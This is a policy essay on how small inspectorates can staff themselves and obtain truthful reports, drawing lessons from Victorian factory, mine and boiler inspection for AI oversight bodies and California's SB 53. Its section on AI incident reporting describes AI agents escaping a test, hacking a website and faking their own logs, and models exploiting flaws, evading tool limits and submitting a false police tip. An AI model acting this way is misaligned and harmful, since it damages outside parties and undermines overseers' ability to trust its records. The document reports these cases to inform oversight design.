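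Some officials had wanted the women to serve only as assistants, but the women received an inspector's powers over trades that employed women. Anderson thinks this freed them from working to standards that men had already set. She was not a neutral judge of her own branch, but she also cites the Home Office's most senior official, who told another royal commission in 1913 that the women's work was as good as the men's.

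An AI inspectorate can have a similar gap even if its staff are excellent programmers. A machine-learning engineer can get a model to produce instructions for growing a pathogen, but it takes a biologist to judge whether they would work. Partly for this reason, UK AISI recruits separately for a chemical and biological team.

### What the AI bodies pay

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has gone furthest in avoiding the usual constraints of public employment. Its *About* page says its founders designed it "like a startup in the government". Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until recently, came from OpenAI. Adam Beaumont, who served as interim director, had been head of AI at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas.

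Most of the institute's offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, a copy of one of the institute's adverts, shows how it reaches the top figure within a civil service pay system, by adding a technical allowance of £76,230 to a base salary of £68,770. The post sits outside the government's usual pay framework for digital staff. The institute pays its pension contribution of about 29% on the base salary alone, so the pension is less generous than the total pay suggests.

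| Employer | Pay for technical staff | Source |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, most offers | £65,000–£145,000 (about $87,000–$195,000) | UK AISI adverts |
| EU AI Office, 2025 adverts | $55,000–$120,000, lightly taxed | Transformer |
| Leading AI companies | Often $1 million or more, and hundreds of millions in a few cases | Transformer |

The EU and company figures come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (September 2025). Company packages usually include shares, so their value can rise or fall. Even with a generous allowance for that, someone at the top of UK AISI's normal range earns about a fifth of what a good engineer can make at a frontier developer.

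UK AISI cannot afford to close this gap. Paying 100 technical staff $1 million a year each would cost about £74 million, more than its whole budget of £66 million, so it depends on people who will accept less, at least for a while. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages for what some called a "tour of duty". Some may have savings from their previous jobs, much as Horner had a private income.

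Pay is only part of the problem. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that rigid promotion structures can frustrate staff. He also thinks that some well-meant hiring rules, such as hiding candidates' names and using standard interview panels, can make it harder to spot people with rare skills. In a small field, a recruiter learns more from knowing that a candidate wrote an important piece of software than from asking a standard set of questions. But hiding names protects candidates from prejudice, so an inspectorate that stops doing it has to find another way to protect them. The institute has been piloting "Class Approvals", which allow faster hiring within the normal standards for interviews and oversight.

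Security clearance is harder to get around. The advert on IT Jobs Watch requires a clearance level for which applicants need at least two years' residence in the UK. Another on the same site, *Research Scientist*, for the chemical and biological team, requires a higher level, largely limited to UK nationals. The institute can therefore hire a foreign researcher but may have to keep them off its most sensitive work. Wallich says long and restrictive vetting can stop such experts from sharing what they know in classified settings.

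The EU AI Office has more legal power than UK AISI but a weaker position as an employer. Its staff must be EU citizens, and it faces political pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. In September 2025 the office still had no lead scientific adviser, although applications had closed in December 2024, and no head of its safety unit. Many European specialists had moved to America for higher pay or preferred London or Paris to Brussels. At least two of the office's staff left for UK AISI in 2025, although one of the safety unit's early recruits had come from there. The office had also hired from Google and Oxford, so good people were willing to work there when it made them an offer.

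CAISI competes with the companies it tests for much the same people. In 2025 the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposed giving CAISI special hiring powers, access to the government's higher pay scales for senior scientists, and retention bonuses. It also called for 80 to 150 technical staff, but CAISI's present budget would pay for only a fraction of them, so faster hiring would not help much without more money.

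### What each remedy costs

Special pay scales are the most direct remedy and cost less than they might seem to. Paying UK AISI's top technical allowance to 100 people would cost £7.6 million, under 12% of the institute's budget. The drawback is resentment from colleagues in the same department who may do equally difficult work without the allowance. Allowances also do little to keep staff who can only get a rise by changing posts. Antonia Romeo, the head of the UK civil service, complained in November 2026 that this was how rises worked across the service, according to EconoTimes' *UK Civil Service Chief Seeks Pay Reform to Address Staff Turnover* (2026). Rewarding people for staying in a post would help, though some of the money would go to people who would have stayed anyway.

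Short terms of two or three years make a pay cut easier to accept, and they bring in people with recent experience. They also use up working time. A simple estimate is

share of time worked = (stay − training) ÷ (stay + vacancy)

Suppose that a new specialist needs four months to become useful and that a post stays vacant for six months between specialists. If people stay two years, the inspectorate gets 20 months of useful work out of every 30, or 67%. If they stay four years, it gets 81%. If they stay two years but the inspectorate cuts the vacancy to two months, it gets 77%. Faster hiring can recover most of the working time lost to short terms, and it is probably easier than persuading someone with an offer from a laboratory to stay another two years.

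The estimate leaves out institutional memory. Horner served for 26 years and knew most of the evasions that mill owners had tried. He retired at 73, about two years later than he might have, because he thought the pension inadequate. UK AISI's leadership has turned over much faster. Leung stepped back from her full-time post at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In October it was inviting interest in the post of research director. By late November it had two new directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). A body with this much turnover needs to write down what it learns about each developer, because otherwise its inspectors will know less about past inspections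 than the developers do.

Secondments are temporary loans of staff from another employer, which often keeps paying their salaries. They suit staff from universities and intelligence agencies, who can return to secure jobs. An engineer seconded from a frontier developer would bring the most current knowledge but would also have a conflict of interest. The engineer would return to the developer knowing how the inspectorate tests models.

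Expert panels give an inspectorate access to people who would never take a government job. The AI Act requires the 60 members of the EU's scientific panel to be independent of any company that provides AI models. That rule protects the panel's credibility but excludes many of the people who know most about how developers train their models. If each member gave one day a month, the panel would supply 720 days of work a year, about as much as three full-time officials, so it is better used for hard questions that come up occasionally, such as whether a new result amounts to a systemic risk.

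The early factory inspectors also relied on outside experts, the surgeons who certified children's ages. By 1840 the inspectors controlled the appointment of these surgeons, and they later insisted on choosing only those whose independence they could trust. An AI oversight body that relies on outside experts needs the same control over whom it consults.

Sharing a team between countries would stop governments from bidding for the same few specialists. When an inspector moves from Brussels to London, Europe has no more inspectors. But a shared team would find it hard to handle secrets, because each government has its own vetting rules. It would also find it hard to serve both the EU AI Office, which can fine companies, and UK AISI, which depends on their consent. A developer might show less to a British researcher whose colleague worked for the European regulator. Joint work on test methods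 avoids most of these difficulties because it does not require anyone to share a company's secrets.

Software that runs routine tests can help an inspectorate do more with few experts. UK AISI publishes many of its testing tools, so other governments do not have to hire engineers to build the same ones. These tools mostly save repetitive work, and an inspectorate still needs staff senior enough to recognise when a test no longer measures what it should. Laboratories are most likely to hire away these senior staff.

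## How to get truthful reports from firms

Even an inspectorate with excellent staff sees very little of an industry for itself. For the rest it depends on self-reporting, a firm's own account of its records, accidents, tests or breaches. Firms report on themselves in four main ways, each with its own weakness:

- They keep standing records, such as registers of working hours, in case an inspector asks to see them. They can falsify these.
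- They send accident notices when something has gone wrong, and may leave accidents out or make them sound milder than they were.
- They sometimes confess to breaches that the inspectorate might never have found, though most have little reason to.
- They write safety reports, which describe in their own words the dangers of their work and how they control them. These are seldom plainly false, but can be so vague that an inspector has nothing to check.

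Reports also take up inspectors' time, so a small inspectorate should ask only for what it intends to read. In August 1838 the House of Commons ordered figures on how many people each factory employed and what powered it. Horner said in *Inspectors of Factories*, his January 1839 report to the Home Secretary, that examining, copying and sorting the answers had occupied one man full-time for over a month and would take him nearly as long again.

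### A surgeon's word for a child's age

The limits in the 1833 Act depended on a child's age, but England did not yet have a civil register of births, so Parliament relied on local surgeons to examine children and sign certificates of their age. According to Hansard, an MP explained in 1835 that surgeons could charge sixpence for each certificate, and that children often had to produce a new one when they changed employers.

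Everyone who came to the surgeon wanted him to certify a child as thirteen, so he was a less independent witness than he seemed. A child who passed for thirteen could work 12 hours a day instead of 48 hours a week, which suited the employer and brought the parents more wages. "The truth is rarely told," a Preston doctor wrote to Horner, in a letter reproduced in Spartacus Educational's *Factory Inspectors*. The same page quotes an MP who told the Commons in 1836 that children dressed to look older when they went for their certificates, and that he could name eleven-year-olds who had certificates for thirteen.

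In November 1838, at a mill near Bury, Horner noticed a girl who looked too young for her certificate. Her father, a spinner who employed her as his assistant, admitted that she was between eleven and twelve. The certificate was more than two years old, so he had been working her 12 hours a day since she was little more than nine. The surgeon could not explain it. Horner assumed that someone had tricked the surgeon, and believed that the mill owner knew nothing about it. He reported that his staff had found more forged and altered baptism certificates that quarter than in any before.

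The firm's paperwork was in order and a parent had told the lie, so a penalty on the owner would not have punished the person responsible. Earlier visits had missed the girl. Horner thought she had probably been absent or hidden, because word spread quickly when an inspector was in the neighbourhood. He discovered the lie by comparing the certificate with the child in front of him and then questioning someone who knew the truth.

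Horner tried to turn that comparison into a rule. Saunders's *The Teeth a Test of Age* quotes instructions, evidently Horner's, for surgeons to trust a child's height, strength and appearance over any certificate of age. Surgeons were not normally to pass a child under 3 feet 10 inches without shoes as nine, or one under about 4 feet 3 inches as thirteen. An inspector could repeat the measurement with a tape even years later, because a girl who was too short in 1838 had certainly been too short when the surgeon signed her certificate in 1836.

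The test was unreliable because children of the same age vary a lot in height. The Preston doctor's minimum heights rose by only an inch a year, from 4 feet 1 inch at eleven to 4 feet 3 inches at thirteen, so a tall eleven-year-old would pass for thirteen and a short thirteen-year-old would fail and lose wages. Saunders therefore preferred to judge age by teeth. According to an 1838 review of *The Teeth a Test of Age*, each of the earlier methods, used alone, would be useless in a large proportion of cases.

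Horner's rule was also legally doubtful. It allowed a surgeon to certify a strong child as thirteen even if he knew the child was twelve, which replaced the Act's question about age with one that was easier to answer. When Lord Ashley, who led the parliamentary campaign for shorter hours, challenged the rule in 1837, a minister defended it as a response to fraud, but Hansard indicates that the Attorney-General considered it illegal. Reliable birth certificates became available soon afterwards. They were a better check because nobody at the mill had written them, but Martin found that Horner kept using physical tests and accepted documents only in disputed cases.

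Recorded working hours were harder to check than recorded ages, because an inspector could estimate a child's age from her height but not when she had started work. An owner could enter lawful hours for every child and stagger their shifts in "false relays" so that an inspector could not prove otherwise. This lasted until the law set a normal working day, which made a child's presence after hours a breach in itself.

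### Deaths in the mines

From 1850, coal owners had to notify the Home Secretary of fatal accidents. A death was much harder to hide than a child's age, because the dead man had a family and workmates, and a coroner normally held an inquest. An inspector could therefore compare the owner's notices with records that the owner did not control. The four inspectors, who had the whole country to cover, could also see from the notices which pits had fatal accidents.

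A duty to report deaths gives an inspectorate no warning when a mine roof falls on an empty roadway or someone notices gas in time. The inspectorate has to choose between counting serious events, which firms report more reliably, and counting near misses, which give earlier warning but are easy to leave out.

### When it pays to confess

A breach that has not hurt anyone usually leaves no coroner's record, and the inspectorate may learn of it only if the firm confesses. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when a firm that cares only about money will do so. It confesses when

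penalty for confessing ≤ detection probability × penalty for silence

Suppose that 100 firms have committed the same breach, that inspectors have a 10% chance of detecting it at any one of them, and that the penalty is £50,000. A firm that stays silent therefore pays £5,000 on average. If the inspectorate charges slightly less than that for a confession, all 100 firms have a reason to come forward. If they all do, it collects about £500,000, roughly what it would have collected by catching ten firms, but it knows about all 100 breaches and can get them fixed.

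The discount for self-reporting barely weakens deterrence, because a firm deciding whether to break the rule still expects to pay about £5,000. It also saves work, since inspectors need to investigate only the firms that don't report. Firms that dislike risk benefit too, because they swap a small chance of a ruinous fine for a certain but modest one.

All of this depends on inspectors still visiting the firms that do not confess. The table is based on the same £50,000 penalty and an assumed saving of £2,000 to a firm from the breach.

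| Detection probability | Most that a firm will pay to confess | Does the breach still pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £5,000 | No |
| 5% | £2,500 | No |
| 1% | £500 | Yes |
| 0% | Nothing | Yes |

If the chance of detection falls to 1% and confessing still costs £5,000, firms stop confessing. The inspectorate could get them to confess again by cutting the charge to £500, but then a firm that gains £2,000 by breaking the rule could confess and keep £1,500. The ministry may also mistake the fall in reports for a fall in breaches. If it then cuts inspection further, it will get even fewer reports, however many breaches there are.

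The formula covers only what a firm pays the state. Reporting a breach can also lead to lawsuits and lost customers, so the real cost is often well above the penalty. If the law punishes firms only for breaches they know about, managers also have a reason not to look for them, so a duty to report needs to come with a duty to search.

### Evidence from taxes, pollution and injuries

The best experiment on self-reporting concerns income tax. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven and colleagues, 2011) covers more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. People understated their income by well under 1% where employers or banks had already reported it to the authority, and by roughly 40% where the authority had only their own report.

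The following year, the authority sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, warning that an audit was possible or certain. The letters and the earlier audits led people to declare more of the income that only they reported, but had no effect on income that others also reported, where there was little left to correct. Auditors cannot find everything, so the true gap may be larger than 40%. People who want to evade tax may also choose work whose income nobody else reports, which would account for some of the difference. Still, the effect of a second record is so large that an inspectorate should look for one before it tries to make firms more honest.

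The US Environmental Protection Agency has a policy of reducing penalties for firms that find, disclose and correct their own violations. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel followed industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to study whether those that promised to police themselves under this policy did so. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor records were less likely to keep it.

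In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that facilities that disclosed violations later improved their compliance, and that regulators shifted inspections away from them. The study was observational, so these facilities may already have been improving. But the results fit the theory fairly well. Self-policing worked best where inspection was strong and was least effective at the firms an inspectorate has most reason to worry about.

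Workplace injuries show how much can be missing from employers' records. Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues (2006), in *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?*, matched several sets of Michigan records for 1999 to 2001, including workers' compensation claims. They estimated that the official survey, which relies on employers' injury logs, missed up to 68% of cases. Some of these cases were missed without employers hiding anything, because the survey left out some kinds of worker and people can honestly disagree about whether work caused a bad back.

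The US Government Accountability Office also found direct evidence of pressure when it surveyed doctors and nurses who treat injured workers (*Workplace Safety and Health*, 2009). More than a third said employers or workers had asked them for inadequate treatment so that an injury would not have to go in the log. The mill surgeons had also faced pressure from both employers and workers.

An inspectorate can discourage truthful reports by the way it uses them. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, by the former OSHA official Adam Finkel, explains that the agency chose workplaces for planned inspections by their reported injury rates. An employer could therefore avoid a planned inspection by concealing injuries, and risked one by reporting them honestly.

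### What AI developers must report

According to the European Commission, the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document certain information and supply it to the authorities or to companies that build on the model. The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

California relies more on safety reports. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow what they publish. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which called it "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a system in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check their claims.

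The weak part of California's SB 53 is checking whether firms comply. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on press reports, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Events have so far supported this criticism. In August 2026 the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

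SB 53 also requires accident notices. A developer has 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", or less if someone is in imminent danger, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). The report must state what happened, when, and whether a frontier model was involved. It is exempt from the state's public records law, which makes reporting less damaging to the company but removes the pressure of publicity. Developers send these reports through a confidential channel, along with periodic summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The channel is described in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from the state's emergency office, Cal OES.

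The law failed in its first important case, in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. A state official told a hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the law's four categories of incident apply only after actual harm, much like the 1850 duty to report deaths. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade control, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer could dispute whether each condition was met, and officials would need the details of the incident to decide. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

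The first record of the break-in came from the victim, Hugging Face. The public broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI then published an account and let in outside investigators. Mission Local reports that they could examine only an 18-day period starting on 26 June, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had responded.

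The investigators found that the AI agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. A mill owner who kept a false register knew it was false, but an AI developer can submit an inaccurate report in good faith, because the system under investigation wrote part of the evidence. Inspectors therefore need to know which logs a model could have altered, and should give more weight to those it could not.

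California's penalties give developers little reason to report incidents. SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. If a company thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught, concealing an incident carries an expected fine of at most $100,000, probably much less than the damage a serious incident would do to its reputation. Concealment is far more expensive under the EU's rules, because the maximum fine rises with the company's turnover.

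According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI asked California to strengthen a law it had once opposed. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of risk, including unexpected behaviour and security failures that hurt nobody. To limit the burden, they suggest letting companies file a short notice first and a full report later, and combine and anonymise some reports. They also warn that if only a risk assessment can trigger the duty to report, companies will do fewer or weaker assessments unless the law sets a minimum standard for them.

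Under a broader reporting duty, firms could cover most incidents in periodic summaries and send individual notices only for those that might need a quick response. Otherwise, the duty might produce more reports than a few officials could read.

### Anthropic and the false murder tip

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several incidents that no regulator had found. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how the company's Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

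Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a false tip about a real one. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

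Anthropic took 72 days to discover the incident and nine more to report it. It found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News. California's 15-day limit runs from discovery, so Anthropic would have met it if the law had covered the incident. Such a deadline does not limit how long a firm takes to discover an incident. An inspectorate should therefore ask for the dates of both the incident and its discovery, and treat a long gap between them as evidence of poor monitoring.

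The police could check this report against their own records, where they found the tip marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Outsiders cannot check most of the other cases because Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are fair reasons not to publish the names, but an inspectorate could receive them in confidence.

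An honest report can also be incomplete. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company noticed these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, examined the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incidents as serious.

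Nothing suggests that Anthropic had hidden the fourth incident. It found the gap because it had to hand over the raw material to someone else. This is a good reason for an inspectorate to ask for the underlying records as well as the company's summary, even if it can read only a few of them.

One company's candour doesn't show how much others leave out. Mission Local notes that Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed May incident in which AI agents hijacked a German website.

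### Three checks for a small staff

The easiest way to check a firm's report is to compare it with a record that someone else made. In the AI industry, cloud providers, customers, outside testers and hacked companies may hold such records. The EU AI Office has a separate channel for companies that build on a developer's model, and these companies may notice faults that the developer has not reported.

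Matching can also give a rough estimate of what is missing from both lists. Suppose a developer reports 40 incidents in a year and other sources record 20, of which 10 are on the developer's list. The developer has reported half of the incidents that others noticed. If it is equally good at reporting the rest, its 40 are half of the true total, which is therefore about 80:

estimated total = (firm's list × other list) ÷ incidents on both

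Rosenman and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this method for injuries. The method assumes the two lists are independent. In practice, big incidents are likely to appear on both lists and small ones on neither, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

Safety reports contain claims that nobody but the firm has recorded, so inspectors have to test a sample themselves. They should first insist on claims specific enough to check. If a developer says it tested a named version of a model on a given date, with a given result, it can be asked for the logs, but inspectors can't test a promise of "robust safeguards". They should choose the sample at random after the firm has signed the report. If 10% of the claims are false, checking 20 of them has an 88% chance of catching at least one. If only 2% are false, the chance is 33%. Because sampling can easily miss an isolated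 lie, inspectors should also check the few claims that would be most dangerous if false every time.

Insiders are more likely to know about the single lie, and they can greatly change the result of the confession formula. Suppose that inspectors have a 1% chance of detecting a breach, and that there is an independent 10% chance that an employee will report it with proof. The combined detection probability is 10.9% (1 − 0.99 × 0.90). With a penalty of £50,000, the expected cost of silence rises from £500 to £5,450, so confessing for a £5,000 charge is again the cheaper choice.

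Employees will take that risk only if the law protects them, and SB 53 protects fewer people than its supporters first intended. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The final law mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who sees a colleague alter a test result may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, and a contractor may have even less protection.

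Inspectors can also protect informants by choosing some firms at random for visits and records requests, including firms that report no problems. If inspectors act only after a tip, the firm can infer from any visit or request that someone has talked, and a small team may soon work out who. Random checks make both much harder to guess. They also reduce the advantage that OSHA's method gave to employers who concealed injuries.

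## When to rely on private auditors and insurers

An inspectorate that cannot check enough firms itself can leave some of the checking to others. In a third-party audit, a private body other than the firm does the inspecting, usually at the firm's expense. This adds inspectors without adding to the public payroll, and the auditors may know the industry better than officials do. But the firm being judged is normally the auditor's customer, so it can switch to another auditor if it dislikes the findings.

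### The Manchester boilers

Britain left the inspection of steam boilers on land entirely to private bodies, just as boilers were becoming more dangerous. Those of the eighteenth century rarely worked above 10 pounds per square inch. Engineers later raised the pressure to more than 30, and many of the men in charge did not understand the risk. Some put bricks on the safety valve to get more pressure. One factory inspector knew of a boy of twelve in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers. Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, gives the recorded toll:

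| Decade | Explosions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1840s | 104 | 209 |
| 1850s | 248 | 486 |
| 1860s | 483 | 710 |

Better records and the spread of steam explain part of the rise, but boiler deaths also grew faster than the horsepower of stationary engines. Between 1863 and 1868, boilers killed 390 people, while 244 passengers were killed on the whole railway network.

The engineer Sir William Fairbairn proposed that steam users should employ inspectors of their own. He sent 635 invitations, and 271 users had joined by January 1855, when the Association for the Prevention of Steam Boiler Explosions opened in Manchester. Members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler, and in return an inspector examined their boilers regularly and wrote them a report. Fairbairn wanted to reduce explosions and to remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

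In 1870 Henry Hiller of the National Boiler Insurance Company estimated that private bodies inspected fewer than 20,000 boilers. The country had between 100,000 and 200,000, so coverage was below 20% and perhaps below 10%. Inspected boilers had a good safety record, but a witness told Parliament that the firms paying for inspection were mostly those that looked after their boilers anyway.

This kind of self-selection greatly limits what voluntary inspection can achieve. Suppose there were 150,000 boilers, careful owners had 20,000 of them, and each of those was half as likely to explode as any other boiler. Careful owners would then account for only about 7% of explosions (10,000 ÷ 140,000), so even perfect inspection of their boilers could prevent no more than that.

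Inspectors also had no power to condemn a boiler. The chairman of National Boiler said his company could only refuse to renew the insurance, and he knew of defective boilers that had stayed in use afterwards, sometimes with disastrous results. Many clients would not stop a boiler long enough for a full examination, so the company had to either drop them or examine only the outside.

Private inspection helped to keep the state out. In 1869 three MPs introduced a bill for a national system of registration and inspection. Directors of one boiler insurer came to London to lobby against it, and the sponsors withdrew the bill without a debate. A parliamentary committee then took up the question. Its chairman also sat on the Manchester association's committee. The parliamentary committee rejected compulsory inspection, partly because it feared that this would make owners feel less responsible for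 safety.

The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 required owners to notify the Board of Trade of explosions and let the Board hold inquiries into the causes. It did not provide for inspections, or for the state competence tests for boiler attendants that trade unions had wanted. The inquiries were still an improvement on coroners' inquests, where jurors who knew nothing about engineering almost always returned a verdict of accidental death.

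Deaths had begun to fall about a decade before the Act. From 1878 to 1885 boilers killed around 41 people a year, down from 71 a year in the 1860s, although many more boilers were in use. Explosions fell less, from 48 a year to 41. Bartrip lists private inspection as one possible cause, along with mild steel, better construction, more careful managers, medical care that saved some of the injured, and an 1880 law on employers' liability. Nobody has separated these effects, but so few boilers were inspected that inspection is unlikely to explain most of the decline.

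### What an insurer stands to lose

The Manchester association at first refused to insure its members, arguing that insurance would make them careless. But an inspector who paid nothing when a boiler burst had less reason to inspect carefully, and some owners wanted cover. From 1859 insurers offered inspection and insurance together. They took so much business from the association that in 1864 it began to guarantee the boilers it had inspected.

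In theory an insurer is a better auditor than one who only collects a fee, because a missed defect costs it money. How much better depends on the size of the policy. An inspection pays for the insurer when

cut in the chance of an explosion × payout > cost of the inspection

Many owners insured their boilers for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, just to get a cheap inspection. With 48 explosions a year among at least 100,000 boilers, the average boiler's annual chance of exploding was at most about 1 in 2,000, so the insurer's expected loss on a £100 policy was about a shilling. Even an inspection that removed all the danger would have saved the insurer only that shilling, and the Manchester association charged thirty. Bartrip reports that insurers with little at risk sometimes did not bother to inspect.

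An insurer's payout had to be about £3,000 for thirty shillings' worth of inspection to be worth the money. An explosion at Batley that killed sixteen people did roughly that much damage, so an insurer liable for the whole loss would have had good reason to inspect. A Bradford newspaper suggested that insurers who neglected an inspection should pay for the real damage and compensation. In practice, injured workers could rarely win damages from anyone, so nobody had to pay for most of the harm.

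American insurers began in much the same way. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sold inspection and insurance as a single product and became the leading firm in the trade. It too could inspect boilers only for owners who chose to buy. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state created a board to write boiler rules two years later, and in 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a model code that other states and cities later adopted.

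Private inspectors kept their role under the codes. In many states an insurer's employee still examines the boiler, but that employee must hold a state commission, the code defines what counts as safe, and the owner may not run the boiler without a certificate. Britain made a similar change in 1901, when Parliament required a competent person to examine factory boilers every fourteen months. Compulsory inspection covered careless owners who had never bought a policy, and the certificate requirement gave an inspector's refusal some force.

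### Auditors in Gujarat

Requiring audits is not enough to make auditors honest. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India whose Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollution.

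An audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years running, its teams had to be recertified every two years, and it could lose the right to work if it filed a false report. Despite these seemingly strict rules, some auditors were evidently not taking the measurements. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the measurements for a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

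*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared auditors' pollution readings with independent readings taken at the same plants. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93% of plants within the legal limit, but the independent readings put 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the independent ones. Readings in that range made a plant appear compliant without looking suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

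The researchers and the Board then tried a different system for two years. Their sample was 473 plants, and they randomly chose about half for the reform, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made back-checks, measuring the same pollutants again at a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks.
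- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely they matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new rules. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year, and these firms reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. The old system had therefore given ordinary firms a financial reason to report falsely, not simply attracted dishonest people.

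Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly through cleaner waste water. Much of this drop came from a few very dirty plants, and capping their most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

The Board's penalties probably explain why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. An inspectorate that reforms its auditors should expect companies to improve only where it is willing to punish violations.

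Because the four parts were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this pay had its own effect. The researchers doubt that higher fees alone would have done much, since an auditor whom nobody checks can simply keep the extra money. Two years may also have been too short for back-checkers and auditors to start colluding. The researchers tentatively estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

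The Board adopted the study's main ideas. It approved changes in 2012, and its revised scheme of January 2015 provided for random allocation of auditors, fixed fees and re-checks by academic experts, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study.

Back-checks suit a small staff because each one tests an auditor who has reported on many plants, whereas a direct inspection provides information about only the plant visited. In Gujarat, an audit team could cover up to 15 plants a year. If a team falsified all 15 reports and each had a 20% chance of being re-checked, the chance of at least one re-check would be 96% (1 − 0.8¹⁵). If each had a 5% chance, it would still be 54%.

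### Boeing's authorised engineers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to examine every part of a new airliner before certifying it, so it authorises employees of the manufacturer to approve much of the work on its behalf. By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing had about 1,500 such employees, and the FAA office that supervised them had about 45 staff.

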